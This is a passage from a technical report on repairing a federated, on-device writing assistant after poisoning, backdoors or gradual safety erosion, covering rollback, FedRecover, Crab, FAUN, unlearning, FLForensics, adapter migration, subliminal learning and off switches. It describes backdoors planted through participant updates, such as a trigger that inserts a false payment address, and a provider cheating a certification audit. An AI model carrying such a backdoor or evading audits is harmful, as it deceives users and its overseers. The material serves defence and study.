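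In the experiments, such models reached over 99% accuracy in the audit and less than 30% on new cases of the same kind. The cryptography worked as designed, and the training program ran correctly. A proof of training would not have helped, because the fault was in the data. Common statistical tests that compare the training data with the audit data didn't detect it either. Most of the experiments used decision trees, a simple kind of model, and the evidence for neural networks is preliminary.

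Two assumptions had failed: that the provider did not know the audit data before it finalized the model, and that it trained on honest data. In some cases, knowing a small part of the audit data was enough to cheat. Luck and colleagues examined nine published certification schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable. Several of the papers suggest using public data for the audit or don't specify when the provider sees the audit data.

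The repair is to change the order. The provider commits to its model, the auditor draws a fresh random sample, and the provider proves its result on that sample. zkLLMPoT follows the same order. Luck and colleagues also calculate how much a passed audit then guarantees. Let t be the highest acceptable error rate, n the number of test cases and τ a margin for chance. The auditor accepts a measured error rate of up to t + τ. A model whose true error rate exceeds t + 2τ then passes with a probability of at most

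2e^(−2nτ²)

With 10,000 cases and a margin of 0.02, this probability is below 0.1%. An auditor that wants at most 2% errors can thus be confident that the true rate is at most 6%. Halving the margin takes 40,000 cases. Such audits are practical for simple models. *AudiFair*, by Masserova, Kulkarni and colleagues, presents a method that prevents either side from manipulating the test data. It took 42 seconds to prove a fairness result on 10,000 cases for a model of 100 small decision trees. With zkLLMPoT, proofs for 10,000 texts of 512 tokens would take five to seven days.

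The new order doesn't fix proofs of private training, such as Confidential-DPproof, because the provider has to choose the data and an auditor can't replace it with a fresh sample. The proof can show that the program added the right amount of noise for each record, but the privacy guarantee also depends on each record belonging to a different person. Luck and colleagues suggest that each person could sign their own record, but leave an efficient version of this to future work.

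The writing assistant's operator can use the improved order without a resource-intensive proof. Each night, the phone's protected area would send the hash of the finished adapter, and the operator would send the safety prompts only after receiving it. If the prompts are new, the phone's owner could no longer fit the adapter to them. Luck and colleagues consider secure audits unlikely with public or reused test data.

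## Returning the shared model to an earlier state

When a test, an alarm or a complaint shows that the shared model is unsafe, the operator has to decide how much training to discard. Rollback discards all training after a certain round, while recovery and unlearning are meant to remove only the harm.

| | What the operator does | What the resulting model keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Rollback | Puts a saved checkpoint back into use | Everything learned before the checkpoint and nothing learned after it |
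| Recovery | Produces a sound model through further training or calculation | As much honest training as possible, including some from after the harm began |
| Unlearning | Removes the contributions of named participants | What the model learned from everybody else |

Recovery from poisoning usually means making the shared model unlearn what the poisoners contributed. Researchers judge the result against a model retrained from scratch without the poisoners. Retraining is the most thorough repair, but it usually takes the most resources.

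### A fault that enters in round 125

Suppose the writing assistant's operator saves a checkpoint after every 20 rounds of training. Something harmful enters the shared model in round 125, and the operator notices after round 180. The checkpoints from rounds 140, 160 and 180 all contain the harm, so the latest clean one is from round 120. Going back to it discards 60 rounds, or 300,000 training sessions at 5,000 phones per round. Only the first four of those rounds were free of the harm.

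This assumes the operator knows when the harm began. The table shows what happens if the operator estimates the date and picks the last checkpoint before it.

| Estimated start | Checkpoint chosen | Rounds lost | Harmful rounds still in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 110 | 100 | 80 | 0 |
| Round 125 (correct) | 120 | 60 | 0 |
| Round 150 | 140 | 40 | 16 |
| Round 165 | 160 | 20 | 36 |

Estimating the start of the problem too early wastes some training, but estimating it too late puts a harmful model back into use in the belief that it is safe. If the monitoring data only places the start between rounds 115 and 135, the operator should therefore go back to round 100.

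The operator can narrow the range by testing the saved checkpoints, whose weights it holds. If an owner's complaint includes the phrase that triggers a false payment address, the operator can try that phrase on each checkpoint. This may still miss a recently introduced backdoor. If the backdoor works only 1% of the time at round 140, there is a 37% chance that 100 attempts will all fail to trigger it.

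An operator that kept only its three latest checkpoints would have no clean one left. To be sure of having one, it must keep each checkpoint for at least as long as a fault might go unnoticed, plus the interval between checkpoints. Here that is 55 + 20 = 75 rounds. This needs little storage, because a model with a billion weights takes up about two gigabytes.

Gradual erosion has no clear starting date. In the earlier example, the compliance score starts at 0.98 and falls by 0.002 per round, reaching 0.62 at round 180. If the operator tolerates a total loss of 0.05, the last acceptable checkpoint is from round 20, and rolling back to it discards 160 rounds.

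Rollback also does not remove the cause of the fault. If the operator resumes training from round 120 with the same participants and recipe, the fault will probably return.

### Redeploying a checkpoint and resuming from it

Sending the model from round 120 to the phones again does not reduce privacy, because the operator already has those weights and reusing a released result reveals nothing new about the training data. Training onwards from round 120 does reduce privacy, because it uses people's data again. Personal adapters trained on later versions would no longer match the restored model.

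Google's system for its keyboard strictly limits how far back a program can go when it resumes after a failure. In an example from Daly and colleagues, a program trains for 1,000 rounds, releases a model every 10 rounds and saves encrypted recovery information after every round. If it fails in the middle of round 206, a new copy may resume from the information saved after any of rounds 200 to 205, but not from earlier rounds.

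A copy that resumed from round 195 would run round 200 again and release its result again with fresh noise. Anyone holding both versions could average them and cancel some of the noise that protects the participants. If the noise has a standard deviation of 30, the standard deviation falls to 21 after averaging two versions and to 15 after averaging four. To prevent this, the key service records which recovery information belongs to the latest release and updates this record in the same step as the release.

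The rule is meant to handle crashes, but it would also restrict how an operator could repair an unsafe model. If the writing assistant used this system and had released a model after round 180, the run could not resume from round 120. The operator would have to start a new run from the released weights of round 120 and count its privacy loss separately. In the measure Google uses, the privacy losses of two runs on the same people's data add up. Two runs at the English keyboard model's privacy budget of 0.215 would total 0.43, which raises the corresponding ε from about 4.7 to 6.7.

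A repair usually also changes the training program, for example by excluding some participants. Only the original program can read the old recovery information, so the operator may need new uploads, as with a new kind of test.

### Rebuilding from stored updates

The methods that follow try to save some of the work of retraining. Cao, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *FedRecover*, start again from the initial model, because a server usually doesn't know in which round an attack began. They avoid most of the participants' work by estimating what each one would have sent:

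1. During ordinary training, the server stores the shared model and every participant's update from every round.
2. After a detector has named the culprits, the server discards their updates and returns to the initial model.
3. In each round of the second run, the server estimates the updates of the remaining participants.
4. The participants calculate real updates in the first 20 rounds, in every tenth round after that, in the last five rounds and whenever an estimate is suspiciously large.

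The estimate corrects a stored update for the fact that the model is now different:

ĝ = ḡ + H(ŵ − w̄)

Here ḡ is the stored gradient, the slope of the participant's error at the old weights w̄. The new weights are ŵ, and H describes how quickly the slope changes as the weights change. Suppose a participant's slope was 0.20 when a weight stood at 0.50, and H is 2. If the weight is 0.45 in the second run, the estimated slope is 0.20 + 2 × (0.45 − 0.50) = 0.10. H is too big to calculate for a large model, so the server approximates its effect from recent real updates.

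In one experiment, 40 of 100 simulated participants planted a backdoor in a model that recognises handwritten digits, and the backdoor worked every time. FedRecover and full retraining both reduced its success rate to 1%, and both resulting models misread 7% of ordinary digits. Under the schedule above, each participant does work in 222 of 2,000 rounds, and FedRecover saved participants 88% of their work on average.

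The occasional real updates are essential. In *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Federated Unlearning*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) rebuilt similar digit models by replaying the honest participants' stored updates without correcting them. The resulting models misread 85% to 90% of the digits, close to the error rate of random guessing.

FedRecover suits a group of hospitals better than a fleet of phones, since the operator can't call the same phones back for 222 rounds. Storage is a smaller obstacle. If each phone's update were the size of the personal adapter, 12.6 megabytes, storing the updates from 5,000 phones over 180 rounds would take about 11 terabytes. But the operator would be keeping up to 900,000 readable updates computed from people's private writing. Cao, Jia and colleagues acknowledge that such an archive may add a risk if someone breaks into the server after training.

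Jiang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Efficient and Certified Recovery from Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*, introduced Crab, a method that stores fewer past updates and rolls the model back less far. Crab selects the 60% of rounds in which the model changed most and keeps the 70% of updates in each that were most similar to the average, so it stores 42% of all updates.

Once a detector has identified the malicious participants, Crab adds up how far they shifted the merged updates before each stored checkpoint. It divides this total by the accumulated influence of the honest participants and picks the latest checkpoint at which the ratio is no higher than a threshold, normally 0.3. The honest participants then train from that checkpoint. Each step takes its direction from the new update and its length from the stored update for the corresponding round.

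With made-up figures for the writing assistant, the choice might look like this:

| Checkpoint | Culprits' influence | Honest influence | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| 140 | 8 | 66 | 0.12 |
| 160 | 22 | 71 | 0.31 |
| 180 | 35 | 75 | 0.47 |

Crab would return the model to round 140, although that checkpoint already contains 16 rounds of harm. This choice is deliberate, since a later checkpoint leaves less training to repeat and further honest training may remove a small amount of harm. When Jiang and colleagues raised the threshold from 0.1 to 0.3 in one test, accuracy fell only from 81.3% to 80.5%. At 0.9, accuracy became unstable and clearly worse.

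The experiments with Crab used 20 participants and 40 rounds. When half of the participants were malicious, a digit-recognition model's accuracy fell to 46.7%. Crab restored it to 88.1%, compared with 93.3% for retraining. Crab rolled the model back to round 2 or 3 when half of the participants were malicious and to rounds 5 to 7 when few were, so its adaptive rollback still discarded most of the training.

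### What Crab certifies

The word "certified" in the paper's title refers to a theorem that sets an upper limit on how far the recovered model's weights can be from a retrained model's. The theorem assumes that a small change in the weights has a limited effect on the error and its slope, that no participant's gradient exceeds a fixed size, and that the gradients are correct on average. The limit grows with the number of rounds, and going back to a more recent checkpoint often makes it looser.

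The proof also starts the "retrained" model from the checkpoint Crab selects. If that is round 140, both models begin with the same 16 rounds of harm. They could end up identical and equally unsafe, and the theorem would still hold. The theorem therefore bounds the error Crab adds after the rollback. The harm left in the checkpoint depends on the threshold and on whether the detector identified the right participants.

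### Repairing the damaged model directly

A newer approach starts from the damaged model and needs no clean checkpoint. *Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a version called FAUN. The server averages each malicious participant's updates from the last 10 rounds to estimate the direction in which they pushed the model. It then uses a small clean dataset to adjust this direction towards the most damaging one nearby. For 10 rounds, the server uses the adjusted directions to cancel the malicious participants' influence while the honest participants continue to train. Another 40 rounds of ordinary training restore accuracy.

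The table compares FAUN with other methods after six of 20 participants planted a backdoor in a digit model. FedEraser, an older method, stores updates at fixed intervals.

| Method | Backdoor still works | Accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 99.8% | 97.8% | – |
| FAUN | 0.5% | 97.3% | 124 seconds |
| FedRecover | 0.5% | 90.4% | 744 seconds |
| FedEraser | 1.1% | 91.8% | 490 seconds |
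| Crab | 0.8% | 93.7% | 338 seconds |
| Retraining | 0.3% | 97.8% | 406 seconds |

FedRecover took longer than retraining here. It saves work for the participants, but its estimates require a lot of computing on the server.

The repair was less complete on text. In a model that sorts news articles by topic, FAUN reduced the backdoor's success rate from 44.2% to 2.7%, compared with 0.7% after retraining. If the writing assistant's trigger phrase appeared in 10,000 messages a day, a backdoor that still worked 2.7% of the time would put a false payment address into 270 of them.

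In the example that began in round 125, FAUN would save little, because it needs 50 rounds and rolling back to round 120 and retraining takes 60. It saves more when the operator doesn't know when the harm began and would otherwise have to repeat all 180 rounds. But FAUN assumes that the culprits' recent updates resemble their earlier ones. If they stopped sending harmful updates in round 150, their updates from rounds 171 to 180 would be of no use, and a phone that took part only once, in round 130, would have no updates from those rounds. The server also has to keep everybody's recent updates, because the operator doesn't know in advance whose will be needed.

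In *Dual-Phase Federated Deep Unlearning via Weight-Aware Rollback and Reconstruction*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025) roll back individual weights. For every round, the server compares how far the unwanted participant moved each weight with how far the others moved it. If the unwanted participant moved a weight more than a chosen multiple of the distance the others did, the server returns that weight to its value before the round. With a multiple of 2, a weight that the unwanted participant moved by 0.30 and the others by 0.10 would go back, because 0.30 is more than twice 0.10. A second neural network then removes smaller traces, and a small dataset helps to restore accuracy.

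The process runs entirely on the server and is up to 12 times as fast as retraining. If the participants train LoRA adapters, the server has to store only the changes to the adapters. However, the result combines weights from different rounds into a model that never existed during training, so tests of the old checkpoints are weak evidence about its safety.

A participant who wants to leave can also help repair the model. In *Federated Unlearning Made Practical* (2025), departing participants train once more, and the system reverses the sign of their updates, so +0.05 becomes −0.05. They can do this on their own devices, so the server needs no archive. The system must carefully limit the size of the reversed updates, because large ones would damage the model. A hospital that found errors in its records might cooperate, but a participant who poisoned the model has no reason to.

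*EFU* (2025) encrypts the updates so that the server can't alter or skip an unlearning update, or tell it from an ordinary one. This protects people who want to withdraw unnoticed. It would be a drawback for an operator that has to document a repair, because the server's records couldn't show when the unlearning took place.

Training after a repair can also bring back what the repair removed. *FedCARE* (2026) calls this relearning or, confusingly, "rollback", because the model drifts back towards its state before unlearning. Suppose unlearning moved two weights from (1, 1) to (0, 1), and the next training step would change them by (0.3, 0.2). The 0.3 would move the first weight back towards its old value. FedCARE suppresses that part of the step, which would leave (0, 0.2).

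### Tracing a fault to participants after release

Nearly all of these repairs begin with a list of malicious clients. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) presents a way to find them after a poisoned model is already in use. The method, FLForensics, needs one input on which the planted behaviour appears, as well as the shared model and the clients' individual updates from a sample of rounds, by default every tenth.

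For each participant i, the server calculates how much the stored updates pushed the model towards the wrong answer:

sᵢ = −Σₜ αₜ ∇ℓ(x, y; wₜ) · gₜ⁽ⁱ⁾

Here x is the input, y is the wrong answer and ℓ is the model's error if y is treated as correct. The sum runs over the stored rounds in which the participant took part. αₜ is the step size and gₜ⁽ⁱ⁾ is the participant's update. A high score means the participant's updates made the wrong answer more likely.

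Some honest participants also score highly because the same answer is common in their data. The server therefore calculates a second score, s′ᵢ, for a random input paired with the same answer. An attacker should score high on the first and low on the second, while these honest participants should score high on both.

Suppose phone A planted the false payment address, and phone B belongs to an accountant who types genuine payment addresses all day. A's first score is 5 and its second is 0.5, while B scores 4 both times. The ratio of the second score to the first is therefore 0.1 for A and 1 for B. The cut-off is the same ratio calculated from the phones' combined scores, 4.5 / 9 = 0.5, so the method flags only A. In practice, the method first groups participants with similar scores and then compares the groups.

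FLForensics classified 95% to 100% of participants correctly in tests across five datasets and three kinds of attack, with a fifth of the participants malicious. It wrongly flagged at most 3.8% of the honest participants as malicious. A version without the second score wrongly flagged more than 10% of them in many of the tests.

Retraining without the accused participants doesn't always remove the backdoor completely. In one of the harder cases, FLForensics missed two of 20 attackers, and retraining reduced the backdoor's success rate from 17.4% to 5.6%. The method also struggled with weaker attacks, missing 35% of the attackers in one test where the backdoor worked 20% of the time. Jia and colleagues regard such attacks as less effective, but an operator could hardly ignore a backdoor that put a false payment address in one in five messages containing the trigger.

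All the tests used classifiers with at most 100 participants, so it is unclear how well the method would work for a model that writes text. Using it with phones is also difficult, because if the server stores every tenth round and a phone takes part only once, there is a 90% chance that the server has no stored update from that phone.

FLForensics can also flag innocent participants as attackers if the input is an ordinary error. The cut-off is an average of the suspicious groups' ratios, so at least one of those groups always falls at or below it, even if nobody attacked. Jia and colleagues propose a separate check, which an operator should run before blaming anyone. It treats the input as an ordinary error if every suspicious group has similar first and second scores.

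### Repair without names or individual updates

The table shows what the main methods need.

| Method | Stored individual updates | Named participants |
|---|---|---|
| Rollback to a checkpoint | None | No |
| FedRecover | All rounds | Yes |
| Crab | Selected rounds and participants | Yes |
| FAUN | The culprits' last 10 rounds | Yes |
| Rollback of individual weights | The unwanted participant's updates | Yes |
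| Reversed updates | None | Yes, and they must take part |
| FLForensics | Every tenth round | No, it looks for them |
| Further training on safe examples | None | No |

Secure aggregation hides individual updates from the operator, which rules out most of these methods. The operator could keep readable updates in case the model needs repair, but then all participants, most of whom are honest, would lose that protection.

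If harmless data has weakened the model's refusals, no user is to blame. Removing the phones whose updates contributed most might mean removing nurses, whose data is useful. Even a perfect archive wouldn't help much, because the remaining phones would train with the same faulty method.

The operator can then combine the two methods in the table that need neither updates nor names. It can restore the last acceptable checkpoint the same day to limit the harm, then repair the newer model by training it on examples of safe behaviour, which worked for both Ye and colleagues and Guo and colleagues. For gradual erosion, this repair could save most of the 160 rounds that a rollback would discard. The operator would still have to change the training method, for instance by using smaller training steps or adding safe examples to every round.

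Wang, Ma and colleagues showed that attackers can also target the repair process, so the repaired model needs at least as much testing as the original did.

Backdoors are the hardest to rule out. The researchers could report that a backdoor still worked 0.5% or 2.7% of the time because they had planted it and knew the trigger. An operator that has found signs of tampering but not the trigger can't measure how much of the backdoor remains after a repair. Returning to a checkpoint from before the suspected participants joined would be safer, even though it requires more training.

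## Returning each device to a safe state

Once the writing assistant's operator has a sound shared model on its server, it still has to repair a million phones. A local rollback is safe if it meets five conditions:

- There is good evidence that the target state is safe.
- The phone reaches that state.
- The fault does not come back.
- The owner keeps as much personalisation as safety allows.
- The operator can confirm the result without reading private data.

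A phone can meet some of these conditions and fail others. If the nurse's phone deletes an adapter that has weakened the model's refusals, it returns to a well-tested state at once. But the model also loses the clinical vocabulary it learned over two months, and its refusals may erode again if the phone retrains on the same messages.

### Choosing the target

Without an adapter, the phone runs only the shared model, which the operator has tested on its own computers. This state therefore has the best evidence of safety, unless the fault is in the shared model. In that case, the phone first needs the checkpoint or repaired model that the operator has chosen for all users.

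Restoring an earlier adapter would preserve more for the owner. At 12.6 megabytes each, 60 nightly adapters take up 756 megabytes. Each one passed the gate on the night it was made, but that is weak evidence against a fault nobody was testing for. The phone should test its saved adapters again with prompts aimed at that fault. If the fault persists once it has appeared, the phone can start with the adapter from night 30 and halve the range after each result. It would find the last good adapter in six tests of 25 minutes each, or two and a half hours. Gradual erosion is harder to date this way, because adapters near the limit pass or fail partly by chance.

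An assistant may also adapt without changing any weights. *ComBodied Agents* (2026), a proposal for personal AI agents, counts stored memories and search indexes, as well as adapters, as local learning. It argues that every such update must be inspectable and reversible, and that users must be able to correct, reset or pause it. If the writing assistant had saved a note that its owner likes blunt letters to the neighbour, deleting the adapter would leave the note in place. So the target state has to cover the memory and settings as well as the weights.

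### Removing an adapter exactly

Deleting a separately stored adapter leaves the base weights W₀ exactly as they were. If the phone has merged the adapter into W₀, subtracting the adapter's update BA may not restore W₀ exactly, because compression loses information.

Subtracting an adapter from the merged weights produces a model that nobody has tested, because the merge rounded those weights. Suppose a weight in W₀ is 0.33 and the adapter adds 0.04. The sum is 0.37, but the phone keeps only one decimal place to save space, so it stores 0.4. Subtracting 0.04 then gives 0.36 instead of 0.33. An original weight of 0.38 would also have been stored as 0.4, so no calculation on the stored number can recover the original. Real formats round less crudely but lose information in the same way, and a phone that merges a new adapter every night adds another rounding error each time.

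The phone then needs a clean copy of the shared model, W₀. Since W₀ is the same on every phone, the operator can send it again, and the phone can check its hash. A spare copy stored on the phone would work without a connection but take up gigabytes. It is simpler never to merge an adapter into the only copy of W₀.

### Why an adapter fits only one base

An adapter corrects the weights of the particular shared model it was trained on. Suppose a weight needs to be near 0.40 to match the owner's style. The shared model has 0.50, so the adapter learns −0.10. If the next shared model has 0.43, the same adapter brings the weight to 0.33 instead of 0.40. An error in one layer also changes the input to every later layer.

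Apple enforces the match between adapter and model by requiring developers to train an adapter for each version of its model. It released the second beta of its training toolkit because the model had changed, and each device downloaded only the adapter that fitted its version. *Foundation Models custom adapters* quotes Apple's documentation of two functions for apps, one that lists compatible adapters and one that deletes obsolete ones. A developer can replace an obsolete adapter by retraining it centrally, but nobody can do that for a personal adapter, because its training data stays on the user's device.

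In *Heirloom*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when an old adapter runs on a new base model. They trained personal adapters to predict which of 15 tags each of 19 people would give a film. On Qwen3-4B, the adapted models were right 58.9% of the time. When the researchers copied the adapters to a later version of the same model, accuracy fell to 51.6%, and 23% of the previously correct answers became wrong. The adapters loaded without errors, so a phone that checked only for loading errors would have missed the problem. On the next generation, Qwen3.5-4B, the adapters could not load because the layers were different. The study did not measure refusals, so the effect of a mismatch on safety is unknown.

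The table applies this to the writing assistant after an update from an old shared model to a new one.

| Shared model | Adapter | What the phone runs |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | The pair from before the update, which is a good target only if the fault came later |
| Old | New | A mismatch, which arises if the operator restores the old shared model and phones keep their current adapters |
| Old | None | A model the operator has tested, without the owner's style |
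| New | Old | A mismatch, which arises if phones keep their adapters through an update |
| New | New | A matching pair that still has to pass the gate |
| New | None | A model the operator has tested, without the owner's style |

To prevent both mismatches, the phone can store the shared model's hash with each adapter and load the adapter only with that model. When the operator restores an old shared model, the phone should, in the same step, switch to an adapter it saved for that model or use none.

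### What the owner can keep

Starting again from nothing costs the owner a lot. In the film experiment, a general tagging adapter for Qwen3.5-4B, without any personal training, was right only 46.7% of the time. Heirloom is a method for moving the personalisation to the new base:

1. The old model, with its personal adapter, reads film descriptions stored on the phone and records a probability for each of the 15 tags.
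2. The phone removes the old model from memory and loads the new one.
3. It trains a new adapter until the new model's probabilities are close to the recorded ones.

The phone can train a new adapter without the owner's original tags, using probabilities from the old model with its personal adapter. The new adapter reached 59.5% accuracy, compared with 61.2% for one trained on the tags. Accuracy was only 43.9% when the probabilities came from the old model without the personal adapter, so the personal adapter accounted for the gain. One such migration took 38 minutes and used 20% of the battery on a OnePlus 15 phone.

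Migration is useful after a rollback, but it can also transfer the fault. Chen and colleagues found that it tends to preserve the old model's wrong decisions along with the right ones, while retraining on the owner's real choices corrected more of the wrong ones. An adapter that no longer refuses harmful requests could therefore pass that fault to its replacement. The phone should migrate from the last adapter that passes the new safety test, running on the shared model it was trained for, and keep that model until the migration is finished.

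Tagging films is also an easier task than helping people write. For open-ended text, the new adapter learns from whole answers that the old model generates. In a test with news headlines, migration using 512 stored articles preserved 78% of the benefit of personalisation on one pair of models and slightly over 100% on another.

### Why reverting the weights is not enough

Suppose a faulty shared model made a phone's writing assistant produce needlessly hostile text for 60 days. During that time the phone's owner sent 3,000 messages, and the assistant wrote part of 900 of them. The phone then installs a sound model and deletes its adapter, but the 900 messages are still on the phone. If the phone trains on them that night, the new adapter learns from the faulty model's writing. Any updates the phone sent during those 60 days also remain in the shared model until the operator repairs it on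 the server.

No published experiment appears to have tested this loop on phones or other personal devices. The closest evidence comes from centrally trained models.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes a similar loop in the company's own models. Training rewarded a playful style, and some of the rewarded examples mentioned goblins. The models then mentioned goblins more often, and their answers became training data. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin", and further investigation found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned the creatures less often after OpenAI retired the "Nerdy" personality in March, but retiring a personality does not remove examples from a dataset.

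Some traits are hard to find by searching the training text. In subliminal learning, a model passes on a trait through text that has no visible connection to it. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to love a certain animal and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything but numbers, then trained a LoRA adapter for the same base model on 10,000 of the lists. In one test with Qwen2.5-7B, the share of answers that named wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% with a rank-32 adapter and to 22.0% with a rank-16 adapter.

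Nief and colleagues conclude that the effect is an unstable way to transmit behaviour. It disappeared when they trained all the weights, and it did not occur in Llama 3.1. It also largely depended on using the same standing instruction (the text placed before every conversation) in training and testing. With no instruction in the test, the model with the rank-32 adapter named wolves only 12.9% of the time.

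Unfortunately, the effect could also occur in the writing assistant, which trains a LoRA adapter on text that may come from the same base model and probably uses the same standing instruction every day. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports the effect in all eight of its new training tasks, also with LoRA adapters. But a phone's messages would mix the model's text with the owner's, and a preference for wolves is very different from a willingness to write threats.

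A device could relearn a fault quickly. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), Qwen3-4B adapted to a user who liked short, casual answers. After 50 interactions, its answers beat the original model's more than 85% of the time, and after 200, more than 95%. If a fault of style were learned as easily, one night of 50 messages might bring much of it back. In a longer test, a larger model kept earlier preferences while it learned new ones, so ordinary use can't be relied on to remove a fault.

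The nurse's phone has a different problem. The nurse wrote the clinical notes without the assistant's help, and nothing is wrong with them. If training on such notes weakened the assistant's refusals once, repeating the same training on the same notes will probably weaken them again.

### Keeping the fault from returning

One remedy for the hostile letters is to quarantine the messages from the faulty period, which means leaving them on the phone but excluding them from training. Deleting them would be excessive, since they belong to the owner. Quarantining by date excludes all 3,000 messages, including the 2,100 that the owner wrote alone. If the phone had recorded which model version helped with each message, it could exclude only the other 900.

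Filtering by content would be less reliable. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), models with a hidden preference for an animal paraphrased ordinary text, and strict filters removed unfaithful paraphrases. Training on the remaining text still raised another model's preference for dolphins by 19.1 percentage points when the text was unrelated to the animal, and by 18.1 points when it contradicted the preference. The paper suggests that tracking the data's origin may still work. Even good records have gaps, though, because an owner may retype a suggestion or a colleague may copy a hostile paragraph into a reply on another phone.

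Pausing adaptation stops the relearning immediately, and the owner loses little from a few days without training. But the data is still on the device when training resumes, so a pause only gives the operator time to find the cause.

Of these remedies, only changing the training rule could help the nurse, because quarantine can't fix a problem caused by harmless data. Smaller training steps and added examples of safe behaviour, the changes suggested for the shared model, could also work on the phone.

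A new rule could also limit how much of the training text comes from the assistant. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) analyses models that train repeatedly on a mixture of real text and their own output, and finds that a fairly small amount of real text keeps the process stable. In a simple version, a share α of the data comes from the owner and the rest from the latest model. If R is the owner's own pattern of writing and Pₜ is the model's pattern after round t, then

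Pₜ₊₁ = αR + (1 − α)Pₜ

Each round multiplies the gap between the model and the owner by 1 − α. If the model starts out using a hostile closing line in half of all letters and the owner never uses it, then with α = 0.2 the line appears in 5.4% of letters after ten rounds, while with α = 0 it stays at 50% however many rounds follow.

This assumes that the owner's writing stays the same, but people pick up phrases from their assistants. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) models people and personalised assistants that influence each other, and shows that each pair can settle into its own stable style. An owner who has adopted the hostile closing line no longer provides clean data. Assistants on different phones may also settle into different styles, so a successful repair on one phone is limited evidence that the same repair will work on another.

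If a fault has put model output into people's messages, the best remedy is to quarantine those messages using good records. Safety erosion caused by training on harmless data calls for a new training rule instead. Adaptation can stay paused until the operator knows which problem it has. The phone should then repeat its safety tests over many nights and include tests for related faults. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that training on a model's unrelated output can strengthen a related trait more than the original one. After a fault that produced threats, the operator should therefore also test for insults and blackmail.

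### Staged release and the off switch

A staged release limits how many people a fault can reach. The operator might send a new shared model or training program to 10,000 randomly chosen phones, then to 100,000, and then to every phone. With central noise at ε = 1, the operator can detect a fault once about 11 phones fail, so the first stage can reveal a fault that affects slightly more than 0.1% of phones.

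A staged rollout can't reveal a fault that takes longer to develop than the stage lasts. An adapter that stops refusing harmful requests after 100 nights of training will look fine after a week. The operator could keep the first group several weeks ahead of everyone else, which would give early warning of slow-developing faults but delay every improvement.

Like any release, a rollback may put phones into a combination of model and adapter that nobody has tried. Before each update, the operator can rehearse the rollback on test phones that have already trained adapters on the new model.

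An off switch is faster than a rollback because it doesn't require a repaired model or a download of several gigabytes. It is a short signed message that instructs phones to stop training, ignore their adapters or, in the worst case, turn the assistant off. Phones must still connect to receive it. If 900,000 of the million phones connect on the first day, and a tenth of the remainder on each later day, about 25,000 will still be running the faulty adapter after two weeks.

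For phones it can't reach, the operator could set each adapter to expire 14 days after the phone's last contact, at which point the phone falls back to the shared model. A sailor on a long voyage would still have the assistant, but without the personal style. If the shared model itself is faulty, the phone has to use an older stored copy or turn the assistant off.

Someone who stole the key to the switch could disable the assistant for everybody. The operator can limit the damage by giving the switch its own key, which can pause training and disable adapters but can't install anything.

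### Protection against forced downgrades

Software-update systems block returns to old versions because attackers can exploit flaws that newer versions have fixed. The Update Framework, a public specification for secure updates, defines a rollback attack as tricking a device into installing software older than a version it had already recorded as available. The specification also covers freeze attacks, in which an attacker keeps sending outdated information so the device never detects an update.

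The protection relies on three signed lists. The first gives the size and hash of every file that devices may install. The second gives the version number of the latest first list, and the third, which the server signs again at regular intervals, identifies the latest version of the second. Each list has a version number and an expiry date. If a device receives a list with a lower version number than the one it already trusts, it discards the list, stops the update and reports the failure. It also stops the update if a list has expired.

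These checks apply to the version of the list, not the age of the files on it, so the operator can still restore an older model. Suppose list 57 names the shared model from round 180. To return to the model from round 120, the operator writes list 58 with the old model's hash, signs it with the required number of keys and updates the other two files. Phones accept list 58 because its number is higher, and then install the older weights. If an attacker resends the genuine list 41, which named the same old model months ago, phones reject it because its number is lower. The operator must be able to reach its signing keys in an emergency, although the specification recommends keeping most of them offline.

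If a phone has been offline for months, its lists will have expired. It can fetch the current ones when it reconnects. The specification leaves what happens until then up to the application, so the operator has to build the fallback to the shared model.

Rules for firmware, the basic software built into a device, can be stricter. MITRE's *MID-030*, a guide to such protections, describes a design in which a device permanently refuses older firmware once a newer version has started successfully. This stops attackers from reinstalling older firmware to exploit its flaws, but it also stops the user from returning to the last version that worked if the new one has errors. Trusted Firmware-M's *Rollback protection in TF-M secure boot* describes a more flexible design, which uses a security counter separate from the version number. Developers raise the counter only when they fix a security flaw,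 and the device accepts any older version with the same counter value.

An operator could give its shared models such a counter. If the models from rounds 120 and 180 both have counter 4, a phone can move between them. Once the operator releases a repaired model with counter 5, phones refuse the harmful model from round 180. They also refuse the sound one from round 120, unless the operator signs it again with counter 5. The operator should also distribute the model separately from the phone's operating system, because otherwise restoring an old model could bring back old security holes.

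A program can implement a correct specification incorrectly. Ubuntu's *CVE-2022-29173* (2022) describes faulty rollback checks in go-tuf, a Go implementation of The Update Framework, that let attackers make devices install outdated software with known weaknesses. Operators should therefore test both that phones accept list 58 and that they reject list 41.

None of this covers personal adapters, because the operator never sees or signs them. If an owner restores a phone from last month's backup, the harmful adapter may be restored too. The phone can guard against this by storing with each adapter the number of the program that trained it, and rejecting adapters from programs that the operator has withdrawn.

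### Confirming the result

In Uptane, a standard for vehicle software updates, a version manifest records which software is installed on each of a vehicle's control units. A phone could report the hash of its shared model, whether an adapter is active and which training rule applies. Attestation makes this report hard to fake. The operator needs only totals, for instance 960,000 phones on list 58, 15,000 on list 57 and 25,000 that have not reported, which it should count as unrepaired.

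A matching hash is strong evidence that a phone without an adapter is in a safe state, because the operator has tested those exact weights. A phone with an older or migrated adapter has to run the safety prompts again, because its report identifies what is installed but not how the model behaves.

### ZK-APEX

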